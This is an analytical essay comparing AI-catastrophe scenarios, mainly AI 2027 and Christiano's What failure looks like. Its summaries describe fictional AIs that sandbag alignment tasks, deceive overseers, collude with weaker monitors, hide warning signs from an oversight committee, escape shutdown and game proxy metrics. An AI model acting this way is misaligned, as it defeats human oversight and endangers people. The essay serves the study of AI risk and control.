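# AI failure stories with no decisive choice: multipolar and agentless accounts compared with scenarios built on leaders' decisions

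## Two kinds of story about how AI could end in catastrophe

Researchers who think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, often make their case through scenarios. A scenario sets out a possible sequence of events step by step, which lets a reader see where the argument might fail. The scenarios differ on the technology and the dates, and also on whether the catastrophe comes from what particular people decide or from the situation in which everyone is deciding.

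In one plot, an AI company finds signs that its most capable system has been deceiving the staff who oversee it. A rival is a few months behind, and after an argument, a committee votes to keep the system running. The system designs a successor that serves the system's ends instead of the company's, and people soon lose control for good. In another plot, no one makes a comparable decision. Thousands of firms buy software that manages a business better than their managers do. Firms that hold back lose customers, so they buy it too, or close. Banks and regulators automate to keep pace. The economy grows and goods are cheap, but eventually nobody, including the owners, can steer the economy or stop it when it starts to use up things that people need to live.

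The first plot is a much shortened version of Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025). The second borrows from the "production web", an imagined network of automated companies in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

A decision-centred scenario is a story of AI catastrophe whose outcome depends on identifiable choices by a few people. Such a scenario often has a branch point, where it splits into different endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues, for example, wrote an ending in which the race continues, then went back and added an alternative branch. In an agentless story, people and AIs act, but no plan or choice by any one of them explains the catastrophe. Despite the name, these stories contain many agents. Managers sign contracts, ministers relax rules, AI systems negotiate with one another, and each may be acting sensibly.

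A rough way to tell the two kinds of story apart is to ask whether the ending would change if one or a few of the people involved decided differently. The first plot would end differently if a couple of committee members voted the other way. The second would end the same way even if one firm refused to automate, because a competitor would take its customers.

The test classifies explanations more than events. Critch points out that if something like the production web happened, a historian could describe it as the combined behaviour of many agents, none of them mainly responsible, or as the result of competitive pressure that gradually shut humans out. He thinks both descriptions would be true, much as chemistry and biology both describe a human body. An older kind of story, in which a single AI becomes vastly capable and carries out its own plan to take over the world, fits neither label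 because the AI's plan explains the outcome.

Intent alignment, an AI safety term that recurs in all of these stories, means that an AI system is trying to do what the person or body it works for wants. It does not guarantee that the system succeeds, or that what its employer wants is good for anyone else. The suspect AI in the first plot lacks intent alignment, while each firm's management software in the second might be aligned with that firm, at least for a while.

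A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gives the example of reported crime as a proxy for actual crime. A police force, or an AI system working for one, can lower reported crime by discouraging complaints. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, may be slow or fast. Some writers call any takeoff without a sudden jump "slow", while others use the word for one that takes many decades.

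### Speed, number of powers, and cause

Discussions of AI catastrophe often conflate three questions. Is the change slow or fast? Is the world unipolar, with one dominant actor or AI system, or multipolar, with several of comparable power? And do choices or circumstances explain the catastrophe?

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) mixes up the speed of a catastrophe with its cause. It sorts the literature by speed, setting "gradual" scenarios, including "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) by Kulveit and colleagues, against accounts of sudden takeover, among which it counts *AI 2027*. But Jedlička's main complaint about the gradual scenarios is that they leave out human agency and conflict, so that a society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. That is a complaint about cause, and it would apply equally to a fast story with the same omission. The terminology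 adds to the confusion, because Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work Jedlička also discusses, uses "decisive" for catastrophes that are abrupt and dire, whether or not anybody decided on them.

Critch separates the first two questions with a grid that crosses slow and fast takeoffs with unipolar and multipolar ones, but then asks readers not to focus on speed. His "flash war", one of the fast stories, shows why. Two countries rely on AI to detect attacks, each has promised to answer an attack with annihilation, and a false alarm sets off a war that kills everyone. The war is over almost at once, but it is explained by the threats the two countries had already made against each other.

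A story with several competing powers can still follow the decisions of particular actors. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 variation on *AI 2027*, gives the leading company two competitors, each only a month behind, and describes the contest through the moves of particular companies and AIs. Slow change can also end with a single winner. In a story Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2019, many AI systems spread through the economy without any sudden jump, until one of them buys enough computing hardware and puts enough effort into improving itself to defeat the rest.

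| Story | Speed | Powers | What explains the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Fast | One company dominant in the US | Choices by a few leaders |
| AI Futures Project's rival AIs | Fast | Three companies, a month apart | Choices by companies and by AIs |
| Flash war | Fast | Two armed states | Circumstances: deterrence by mutual threat |
| Production web | Slow | Many automated firms | Circumstances: competition to produce |
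| Kokotajlo's 2019 story | Slow | Several, then one | One AI's plan |

The three questions are logically separate, but their answers are probably somewhat correlated. Christiano expects that with a fast enough takeoff, AI would not spread widely before the failures began, and the same failures would happen inside one laboratory. Faster takeoff also seems to favour a single winner. If AI speeds up research so much that a year's lead equals a century of progress at today's pace, rivals may be unable to catch up. But if everything speeds up, including how fast rivals copy one another, gaining a year's lead would be as hard as gaining a century's lead would be now. The truth is presumably somewhere between these two cases, but nobody knows where.

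### Accident, misuse and structure

The third question is older than AI scenarios, since historians argue about wars and revolutions in much the same terms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) brought it into AI policy in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers unethical uses of AI, such as making fake video for political disruption. Accidents involve systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, where one finds a culprit to deter or an engineer who should have been more careful.

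They proposed adding structure, meaning the environment and incentives that surround the people making decisions. Structural risk arises from the situation actors are in, rather than from one actor's malice or error. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, which worked as designed and which nobody misused. According to one prominent but still contested account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war.

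People who think about AI risk in terms of misuse or accidents expect that there would be less harm if one person had behaved differently. People who think about it in terms of structure assume that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

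AI can change existing structures, and those structures can make AI more dangerous. If better data processing let one state find another's hidden missiles, for example, both would have reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. A 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian illustrates the second effect. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

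The Uber case also shows why structure shouldn't be treated as a separate category of risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) argues that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". One can still ask how much the incentives contributed to a given harm, and how much changing them would help. A reader replied that even "accident" was too kind a word for Uber, since the engineers must have realised that disabling a brake would probably make the car less safe. Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) prompted a similar exchange about harms that nobody intends but somebody negligently allows. The objection seems right. The engineers made a choice under pressure. Whether theirs is a story about a decision depends on what other engineers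 would have done in the same jobs, which is hard to establish even for a real event that was officially investigated.

### Sorting the takeover scenarios

By 2021, so many scenarios had been published that people had begun to lose track of how they differed. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven of them. It defines takeover as a situation in which AI systems whose goals are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. The typology therefore excludes deliberate misuse and wars between humans.

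In their view, three variables are enough to tell the seven apart: speed, the number of systems that take over, and the way the systems' goals go wrong. In an outer alignment failure, developers train a system towards the wrong objective and it pursues that objective. In an inner alignment failure, the system comes out of training with a different goal from the one developers trained it towards.

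Clarke and Martin order most of the slow stories by how far the systems' goals are from what people want. To explain the ordering, they compare the training objective to a window through which the AI sees the world. The window is made up of human feedback and measures such as unemployment or approval ratings, and the system learns to make the view through it look good.

In the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, the AI systems' scores reflect much of what happens in the world. The systems cannot do gross harm without lowering their scores, so life continues to look tolerable while people lose control, and Clarke and Martin give roughly even odds that the AIs leave some humans alone. In a later story by Christiano, the scores reflect less. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors' AI to report revenue that does not exist. People patch the fault, but similar faults return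 in subtler forms until the systems' easiest option is to seize the sensors and remove anyone who might interfere. In the production web, the scores reflect little besides output, and extinction becomes the only likely result. The second part of *What failure looks like* describes an inner alignment failure, in which systems pick up arbitrary goals, behave well while they are weak, and stop behaving well when they no longer need to.

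The point of no return comes earlier as one moves down this list. The stories also become harder to believe in one respect, because badly aimed systems cause more visible accidents along the way, and an author has to explain why people keep deploying them. The usual explanation is competition, which has to be fiercer when the accidents are worse. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on power-seeking AI, had already noticed that some of these stories need competitive pressure stronger than anything seen before. Clarke and Martin list such pressure among their secondary variables, since they do not need it to tell the seven scenarios apart. It matters much more for explaining causes, because several of the slow stories depend on it.

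### Which stories researchers find likely

The only serious attempt to find out how specialists weigh these scenarios against each other is now old. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 replied. The researchers were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that the catastrophe had taken each of these forms.

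Respondents could choose from five forms of catastrophe, or "other". One was rapid takeover by a single hostile AI, labelled "Superintelligence". Two came from *What failure looks like*: AIs that pursue easily measured goals, and AIs that training has accidentally made influence-seeking, meaning they gain and keep power whatever their other goals. The other two were war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse.

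The median answers were nearly level, between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other", but individuals' answers were much less even. Almost two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The median respondent put 50% in total on the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, and 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field.

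The survey is weak evidence on the role of choices versus circumstances. Only the scenario about easily measured goals is plainly agentless. "War" would have covered both a flash war and a war started by one reckless leader. The survey predates Critch's post and "Gradual Disempowerment", and most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up. Clarke and colleagues themselves advise caution, partly because the scenarios overlap.

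Later researchers have mostly asked different questions. In a much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, more than half of respondents thought AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. In interviews for FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), takeover by unaligned AI was the most common account of how things could go wrong, though some interviewees preferred structural accounts, including gradual disempowerment and the collapse of human institutions.

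*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the newest study that bears on causes. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, the same score as dangerous AI capabilities and as AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The term refers to a race that pushes developers or states to release unsafe systems. Concentration of power scored 3.47.

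Assuming no new safeguards, the experts on average gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years, against 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, with wide and overlapping margins. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the figure for competitive dynamics fell to about 7%, while concentration of power fell less, from 18% to 11%. So specialists now rank the circumstances in which AI is developed alongside the systems themselves as a source of danger. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities overlap, though, since a race is dangerous largely because it rushes out capable systems. Catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democratic norms, which is far below the threshold for an existential catastrophe.

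The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a stricter threshold in May and June 2026, asking about AI-related catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Those forecasts cover such catastrophes however they come about. Because the definition counts deaths, it excludes the ending of Christiano's first story, in which people may go on living, and even grow richer for a time, after they have lost any real say in the future.

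## How a decision-centred scenario works

*AI 2027* is the best-known decision-centred scenario. Its branch point comes in October 2027, when a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against them. The company, OpenBrain, is a fictional American firm that leads the field and has used each generation of its AI to help build the next. Its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human speed, and together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese rival, is two months behind.

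### What the committee knows

OpenBrain trained Agent-4 to follow the Spec, a written set of goals and rules. But the training rewarded success at hard tasks far more than honesty, and outside a few areas where answers are easy to check, it rewarded claims that merely looked honest. The narrator tells readers that, as a result, Agent-4 has goals of its own and plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec.

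The committee has only indirect signs of this. Agent-3, the previous model, has found that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise would normally make a system worse, so perhaps Agent-4 had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity, loosely comparable to brain scans, suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes while working on something unrelated. OpenBrain's safety researchers have also studied test models that were misaligned on purpose, and concluded that if Agent-4 were scheming, their methods would probably neither reveal nor cure it.

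Less worried colleagues reasonably reply that the probes often raise false alarms. They also argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 watches it inside secure data centres. This argument is weaker, because Agent-4 is much smarter than Agent-3 and already runs the company's cybersecurity. The work on test models should probably worry the committee most, since it implies that a clean result on the next round of tests would prove little.

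The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, go back to Agent-3, and build a more transparent system even if it is less capable. The other side argues that a pause would give up America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise, with extra safety training and better monitoring, that would let work continue at almost full speed. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario, adds in its summary that the company and defence officials who decide also have a self-interested reason to continue, because they would lose a lot of power if they slowed down.

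The White House set up this Oversight Committee only weeks earlier, after a whistleblower gave the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Several government employees sit on it alongside OpenBrain's leadership, so some of the people judging Agent-4 also built it. The White House had considered replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backed off when employees protested. The scenario does not name the committee's members or mention any seat for Congress or allied governments.

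In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, so two of the ten members have changed sides. AI 2027 attributes the second result to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, but both are also present in the race ending, because the two branches are identical up to the vote. The scenario simply stipulates the different result. This is a fair way to compare the consequences of two choices, but the reader learns little from it about what would persuade a real committee to stop.

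### From the vote to the endings

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain adjusts the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little. The warning signs go away, but the misalignment remains. Agent-4 behaves more cautiously and designs Agent-5 to accumulate power on its behalf. In November, after some debate, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally. The older models assigned to monitor it are too weak to follow what it does, except for Agent-4, which is colluding with it. Agent-5 can predict what would alarm the committee and makes sure the committee never sees it. The members are delighted with its work and give it more autonomy.

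That same month, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. He fears American dominance, and his safety researchers have frightened him about misalignment. Most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when they are winning, and he agrees. "AI 2027" describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they give it a large role in the armed forces. Chinese AIs make the same case about America in Beijing. The AIs then broker a peace under which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, which secretly serves the AIs it replaces. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

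After the October vote, people make several more choices: to deploy Agent-5, to trust it with more, to refuse the treaty, and to bring it into the military. In principle, any of these could have gone the other way. The October vote stands out because the committee still has evidence the AI did not select for it. Later, the same people decide based on what Agent-5 lets them see. The scenario does not rely on superhuman persuasion. It is meant to hold up even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because the committee had already convinced itself that things were fine.

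In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory through which its copies communicate. The copies now have to write to one another in English, which weaker models can read and check for lies. Several dozen outside researchers join the project's roughly ten alignment specialists. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 and get contradictory answers, and the company finally has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

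The committee gets the evidence that justifies slowing down only by slowing down, so if it votes to continue, it never finds out that it was wrong. This seems to me the scenario's best argument for caution. If the investigation had cleared Agent-4, the committee could have restarted it, though it would have lost some or all of its lead. The vote to continue becomes irreversible within about two months.

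OpenBrain does lose its lead. Safer-1, the replacement, speeds up research twentyfold, against seventyfold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to close the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. By January 2028 researchers have an aligned system, Safer-2, whose reasoning they can read. In February Safer-2's successor sets out the President's options, which include a compromise with China, and he chooses to race instead. That summer the American AI makes a deal with China's misaligned AI, which betrays its own government in return for a share of outer space. The story ends in great prosperity under a world government that the United States controls, with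 a very small group of people in charge of the AIs.

The President turns down a compromise with China in both branches, but people die out in only one of them, so his refusal alone doesn't explain the catastrophe. It matters in the race branch because it closes one of the last ways to stop a system that is already misaligned. The good ending also depends on more than the October vote. The new training method has to work within about three months, rival chief executives have to give up their companies without a court fight, and committee members who daydream about seizing power have to hold back. In April 2028, some people beg for more time before the company moves from its superintelligent system to still more capable ones, but they don't get it.

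### What has to be true for the vote to matter

Ten people can settle so much only because of assumptions made earlier in the story. OpenBrain has no close American competitor. In July 2027 its domestic rivals are releasing systems that approach what it had in January, so when its committee slows the company down, the whole American frontier slows. Had another company been level with OpenBrain, the vote would mostly have settled which company went first.

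Real companies are closer to that position. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) later reported that the leading laboratories wanted government-backed rules that would apply to all of them at once. Experts said that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals.

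The size of the lead also matters. A company two years ahead could stop and investigate with little risk, while one with no lead would fall behind if it stopped. A two-month lead leaves enough time for an investigation but is short enough that people fear losing it. The fast takeoff then makes the choice hard to revisit. If Agent-4 had needed five years to entrench itself, elections, court cases and probably accidents would have happened in the meantime, and the October 2027 meeting would have been one of many.

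People outside the committee react to events but do not make the decisive choices. Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. According to one of the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*, neither Congress nor the courts can stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. Secrecy contributes to their ignorance, since early in 2027 only about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 officials know what the company's best system can do. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external release, so the British learn nothing about systems used only in-house. Outsiders still have some influence. Without the whistleblower, the committee might not have existed, and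 public anger helps bring about the vote to slow down.

The vote also depends on someone catching Agent-4, and AI 2027 says it is "very plausible" that nobody would have. In that case the race ending would follow without a dramatic meeting, and it would be hard to identify the decision that caused it.

### How the authors wrote it

The authors started the story in the present and asked what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again, many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a situation in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people. This process led to the race ending. For the slowdown ending, they looked for the likeliest route from the branch point to an outcome in which humans stay in control. This was harder because they were aiming for a good result from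 a bad position. The two endings are therefore not meant to be equally likely, and the authors thought the vote to continue was more plausible.

They also warn against reading the slowdown ending as advice. They think slowing down is the better choice in October 2027, but they do not endorse many of the other choices in either branch. Their own recommendations came later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo described as a proposal and not a prediction in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

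The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match people in all areas, but the authors' median estimates ran from 2028 to 2035. Scott Alexander, one of the five, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile scenario for speed. The authors are less sure of everything after 2026, when AI in the story starts to speed up its own development. They compare predicting what happens after the branch point to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

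A scenario can be unlikely even if each of its steps is likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. Kokotajlo and his co-authors know this and call their scenario one of many possible futures. Their method is useful for checking whether a path to catastrophe is coherent and for finding where people could leave it, but it is much less useful for estimating how likely catastrophe is.

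### Adding rivals

The assumption that one company would dominate soon became outdated. At the start of 2026 the AI Futures Project observed that several companies were competing for the lead, and it published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* to explore what would follow if that continued. In this version, OpenBrain has two close rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The project also deliberately changed Agent-4's behaviour so that it does not wait quietly for people to shut it down.

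| When | Choice | Who makes it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2027 | Release new agents despite engineers' doubts | Company executives | NeuroMorph's AI removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die |
| September | Let Chinese hackers steal a copy of Agent-4 | Agent-4 | DeepCent obtains it without OpenBrain noticing |
| October | Cooperate with the stolen copy | DeepCent's AI | The Chinese system improves rapidly |
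| October | Merge NeuroMorph into Elaris | The two companies' leaders | They unite behind one model, Elara-3 |
| Late October | Shut Agent-4 down after ambiguous tests | The US President | Copies survive in China, and Agent-4 escapes from there |
| November | Publish its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and offer its help to governments | Agent-4 | Any state with enough computers can run it |
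| November | Refuse America's terms and use Agent-4 | More than a dozen governments | Agent-4 gains access to weapons |
| December | Limit the response to an Iranian attack on a data centre | US leaders, on Elara-3's advice | The fighting does not spread |
| December | Divide up outer space and sign an arms-control treaty | Three AIs, then the White House and other governments | People keep the Earth but only a quarter of space |

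Competition drives some of the events. Each company puts capability first because it expects to lose to its domestic rivals if it slows down, and that would probably be true even with different executives. But the ending still depends on particular choices. By December, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against one another. A harsher American response to Iran might have given them the war they wanted. The scenario's author also thinks it plausible that the treaty would later collapse and world war would follow, and says he wrote the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. The story is plainly not agentless, though it stretches the label "decision-centred" because AIs make about half of the important choices.

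Rival companies also give the President more options. In *AI 2027*, the only alternative to Agent-4 is an older and weaker model from the same company. Here the President also has Elara-3, a rival company's newest model, which is less capable than Agent-4 but turns out to be aligned. Officials can use it to examine Agent-4 and fall back on it afterwards. Competition pushes companies to release unsafe systems, but it also makes any one company's system easier to give up.

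It is unclear how far this would apply in reality. The author also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important, so comparing the two scenarios does not isolate the effect of having rivals. The story still ends much like the slowdown ending, with AIs dividing up space and designing a common successor to enforce the deal. He tried two other endings, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something about the world or his own lack of imagination. The second explanation is hard to rule out because he borrowed the common successor from the earlier scenario.

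### The case for writing scenarios around decisions

An abstract argument can stop at the claim that a superintelligent AI would find some way to win, but someone who describes November 2027 in detail must work out who is monitoring the AI, which system the monitors depend on, and why nobody shuts the AI down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that working at this level of detail, together with the tabletop exercises, gave them a much better sense of the strategic situation. They compare their work to the American military's practice of gaming out a war over Taiwan, which is useful even though no real war would follow the script.

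Details and dates also let other people disagree precisely. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* called the scenario "way off" and published rival forecasts, the kind of response Alexander had hoped for. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from August 2021, shows that this sort of writing can predict some developments correctly. *AI 2027* says the earlier scenario got many things wrong but anticipated American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and AI systems that reason step by step, all more than a year before ChatGPT. *AI 2027* makes similar forecasts for its early period, such as a score of 65% for mid-2025 agents on a standard test of computer use. The parts about choices are much harder to check. A forecast of a committee's vote can't be scored until the committee exists, and good forecasts about chips and test scores are only weak evidence about how officials would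 behave when frightened.

The form's most practical advantage is that it puts readers in a particular person's position. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario. A vice president who reads that competition erodes human control may agree and still not know what to do about it. One who reads about the Oversight Committee can ask who would sit on it, whether its members would hear directly from the safety team, and what evidence would be enough to stop. An engineer can ask whether the company can cut off communication between copies of its AI at short notice.

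Some of these questions have to be answered years before anyone votes. In the scenario with rival companies, governments can enforce the treaty only because people had already invested in ways to check what other countries' AI chips are doing. Its author says writing the story made this work seem more important to him.

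## Optimising what can be measured, and the spread of influence-seeking systems

Paul Christiano, then working on AI alignment at OpenAI, wrote *What failure looks like* to offer a more realistic alternative to the older story of a single AI that takes over. In Part I, people use AI to get better at achieving whatever they can measure, and gradually lose control of everything else. In Part II, some AI systems turn out to be influence-seeking, and society's dependence on them ends in a sudden breakdown. Neither part includes anything like the Oversight Committee's vote. Christiano thinks these two failures are the most important problems people will face if they fail to solve intent alignment, and he expects each to make the other worse.

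### Getting what you measure

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try a hundred messages on people like Bob and send him the one that works best. Suppose instead that a friend wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Trial and error is little use, because the results may take decades to arrive and people wouldn't agree on how to score them. The friend has to understand what Alice's policies would do and why.

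Organisations have always found measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano claims that machine learning will widen this gap, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies as long as there is a way to measure which ones worked. At present, people who think and argue about the future they want have a real effect on where society goes. He expects their reasoning to become steadily weaker compared with strategies that machines have refined by trial and error.

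People try to prevent this by choosing proxies for what they care about and improving the ones that fail. Christiano does not work through his policing example, but it might go like this. A city buys an AI system to plan patrols and handle calls, and scores it on reported crime. The system tries thousands of small variations. Better patrol routes reduce reports a little, but a longer online form and slower callbacks reduce them much more, because people who have lost a bicycle give up on reporting it. The system can choose the longer form because it scores better, without intending to discourage victims. After a year, somebody notices that insurers are paying out on as many burglaries as before.

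The city responds by adding a survey that asks residents whether they have been victims of crime and how safe they feel. The system learns to send officers on foot patrols through neighbourhoods about to be surveyed, and to send residents cheerful updates about arrests. A university team catches this by comparing surveyed streets with other streets. The city then keeps the sample secret and adds insurance claims and hospital admissions to the score.

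Now the easiest improvements are in other organisations' records. The police system starts sending fraud warnings to insurers, whose own AI systems are trying to cut costs, and the insurers reject more burglary claims. Some of the warnings are right, but the city doesn't have the staff to reinvestigate the thousands of cases needed to find out how many. It buys a second AI system to look for manipulation by the first, and trains it on cases that human reviewers have confirmed. The second system becomes excellent at finding the kinds of manipulation that reviewers can recognise, and the first stops using those kinds but continues with the others.

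The early patches worked because somebody had an easy, independent way to learn the truth, such as the insurers' payouts. But once the city adds a check to the score, the system can raise its score by influencing that check, so each patch tends to leave one fewer independent check. By the last round, the repair work is also trial and error aimed at something measurable, and Christiano thinks people can no longer fix the problem by reasoning about it. A reform that revealed more crime would lower many scores, and he expects that millions of systems with simple goals of their own will eventually oppose large-scale attempts at repair.

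This probably happens more with some goals than with others. A murder usually leaves a body, so a police force would find it harder to hide murders than to create a false sense of security. AI could also make checking easier. A system that honestly reinvestigated those burglary claims would solve the city's problem, but its trainers could only reward reports that looked honest to them. If researchers overcome that limitation, much of Part I no longer follows, which is why Christiano makes the story conditional on a failure to solve intent alignment.

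Christiano thinks it would be hard to say when society as a whole lost control, just as it would be hard to say when the city lost control of its police. Many people vaguely sense that something has gone wrong, but most of their campaigns for reform are badly directed. Some states slow down and fall behind economically and militarily. Investors in increasingly profitable companies try to use the money to change things, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Well-informed people disagree about whether things are going badly, partly because everyone does get richer for a while and partly because looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals. They can reasonably ask whether the AIs' implicit purposes are so much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Human values end up as one of many forces shaping the future, and not an especially strong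 one.

### A more competent society

Christiano returned to these ideas in April 2021 in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the source of the episode with the colluding factory and auditing AIs. The story takes place during a boom, when AI systems run factories, design the robots that work in them, choose investments, and prepare for drone wars too fast for officers to follow. People can judge the designs at first, but later they can judge only the results. They see that shareholders get their money, American cities survive in the war games, and people's account balances go up.

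The people in this story handle AI rather well. They know that a carelessly trained system will cheat them. When AI advisers put their clients' savings into a Ponzi scheme, regulators shut it down, and developers learn from such failures. These efforts aren't enough, because developers can still only train systems on what instruments and investigations will eventually show. Christiano explained in an opening note that he had made alignment somewhat harder than he expected it to be, society more competent, and the outcome worse. So the story is better read as a test of whether competence would save people in a hard case than as a forecast.

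The ending is also more violent than Part I's, even though none of the systems has developed a goal beyond the one it was trained for. People are frightened well before the systems seize the sensors. Christiano compares them to passengers on a train that is already going too fast to jump off and is still accelerating. People understand enough to shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

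The story is least convincing when it moves from many small cheats to a coordinated seizure of the sensors. A system trained to get good scores might just learn habits that usually produce them. It would have no reason to protect the score from people unless it represented the score as something separate from the task. Whether training produces such systems is partly an empirical question, and it matters at least as much for Part II.

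### Why influence-seekers might survive training

Christiano gives organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as examples of influence-seeking outside AI. Influence-seekers like these tend to increase their own influence, so they can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds them back.

Training searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well. Suppose one policy tries to do what its developers want, while another understands its situation and seeks influence for some unrelated purpose. The second also has a reason to score well, because developers will deploy and rely on systems that do, so they can't tell the two apart by score alone.

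Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He gives one reason to expect them to be common, which is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training gradually modifies policies that already do well, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour while the system is still too unsophisticated to benefit from seeking influence. Even then, if the system became sophisticated before it fully understood the goal, making it slightly more influence-seeking would raise its score as much as improving that understanding. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

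Testing for good behaviour can make matters worse. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence, and an influence-seeking system will try hard to pass whatever test the developers use. Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seekers "immune systems" and argues that they work only while the suppressor understands more than the systems it is suppressing. Once AI systems outthink humans, people will have to automate the immune system too, and the automated system may also become influence-seeking.

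This argument shows only that training may fail to remove influence-seekers, not that it makes them more common. Suppose one in a thousand of the policies a developer might end up with is influence-seeking. If these policies score as well as the rest, selection leaves their share unchanged. If they score slightly better, so that the odds of getting one rise by 1% in each round of selection, those odds become even after about 700 rounds. A 1% disadvantage would make these policies rarer at the same rate. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether influence-seeking gives a small advantage or a small disadvantage, which may differ between kinds of training.

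### What experiments have found

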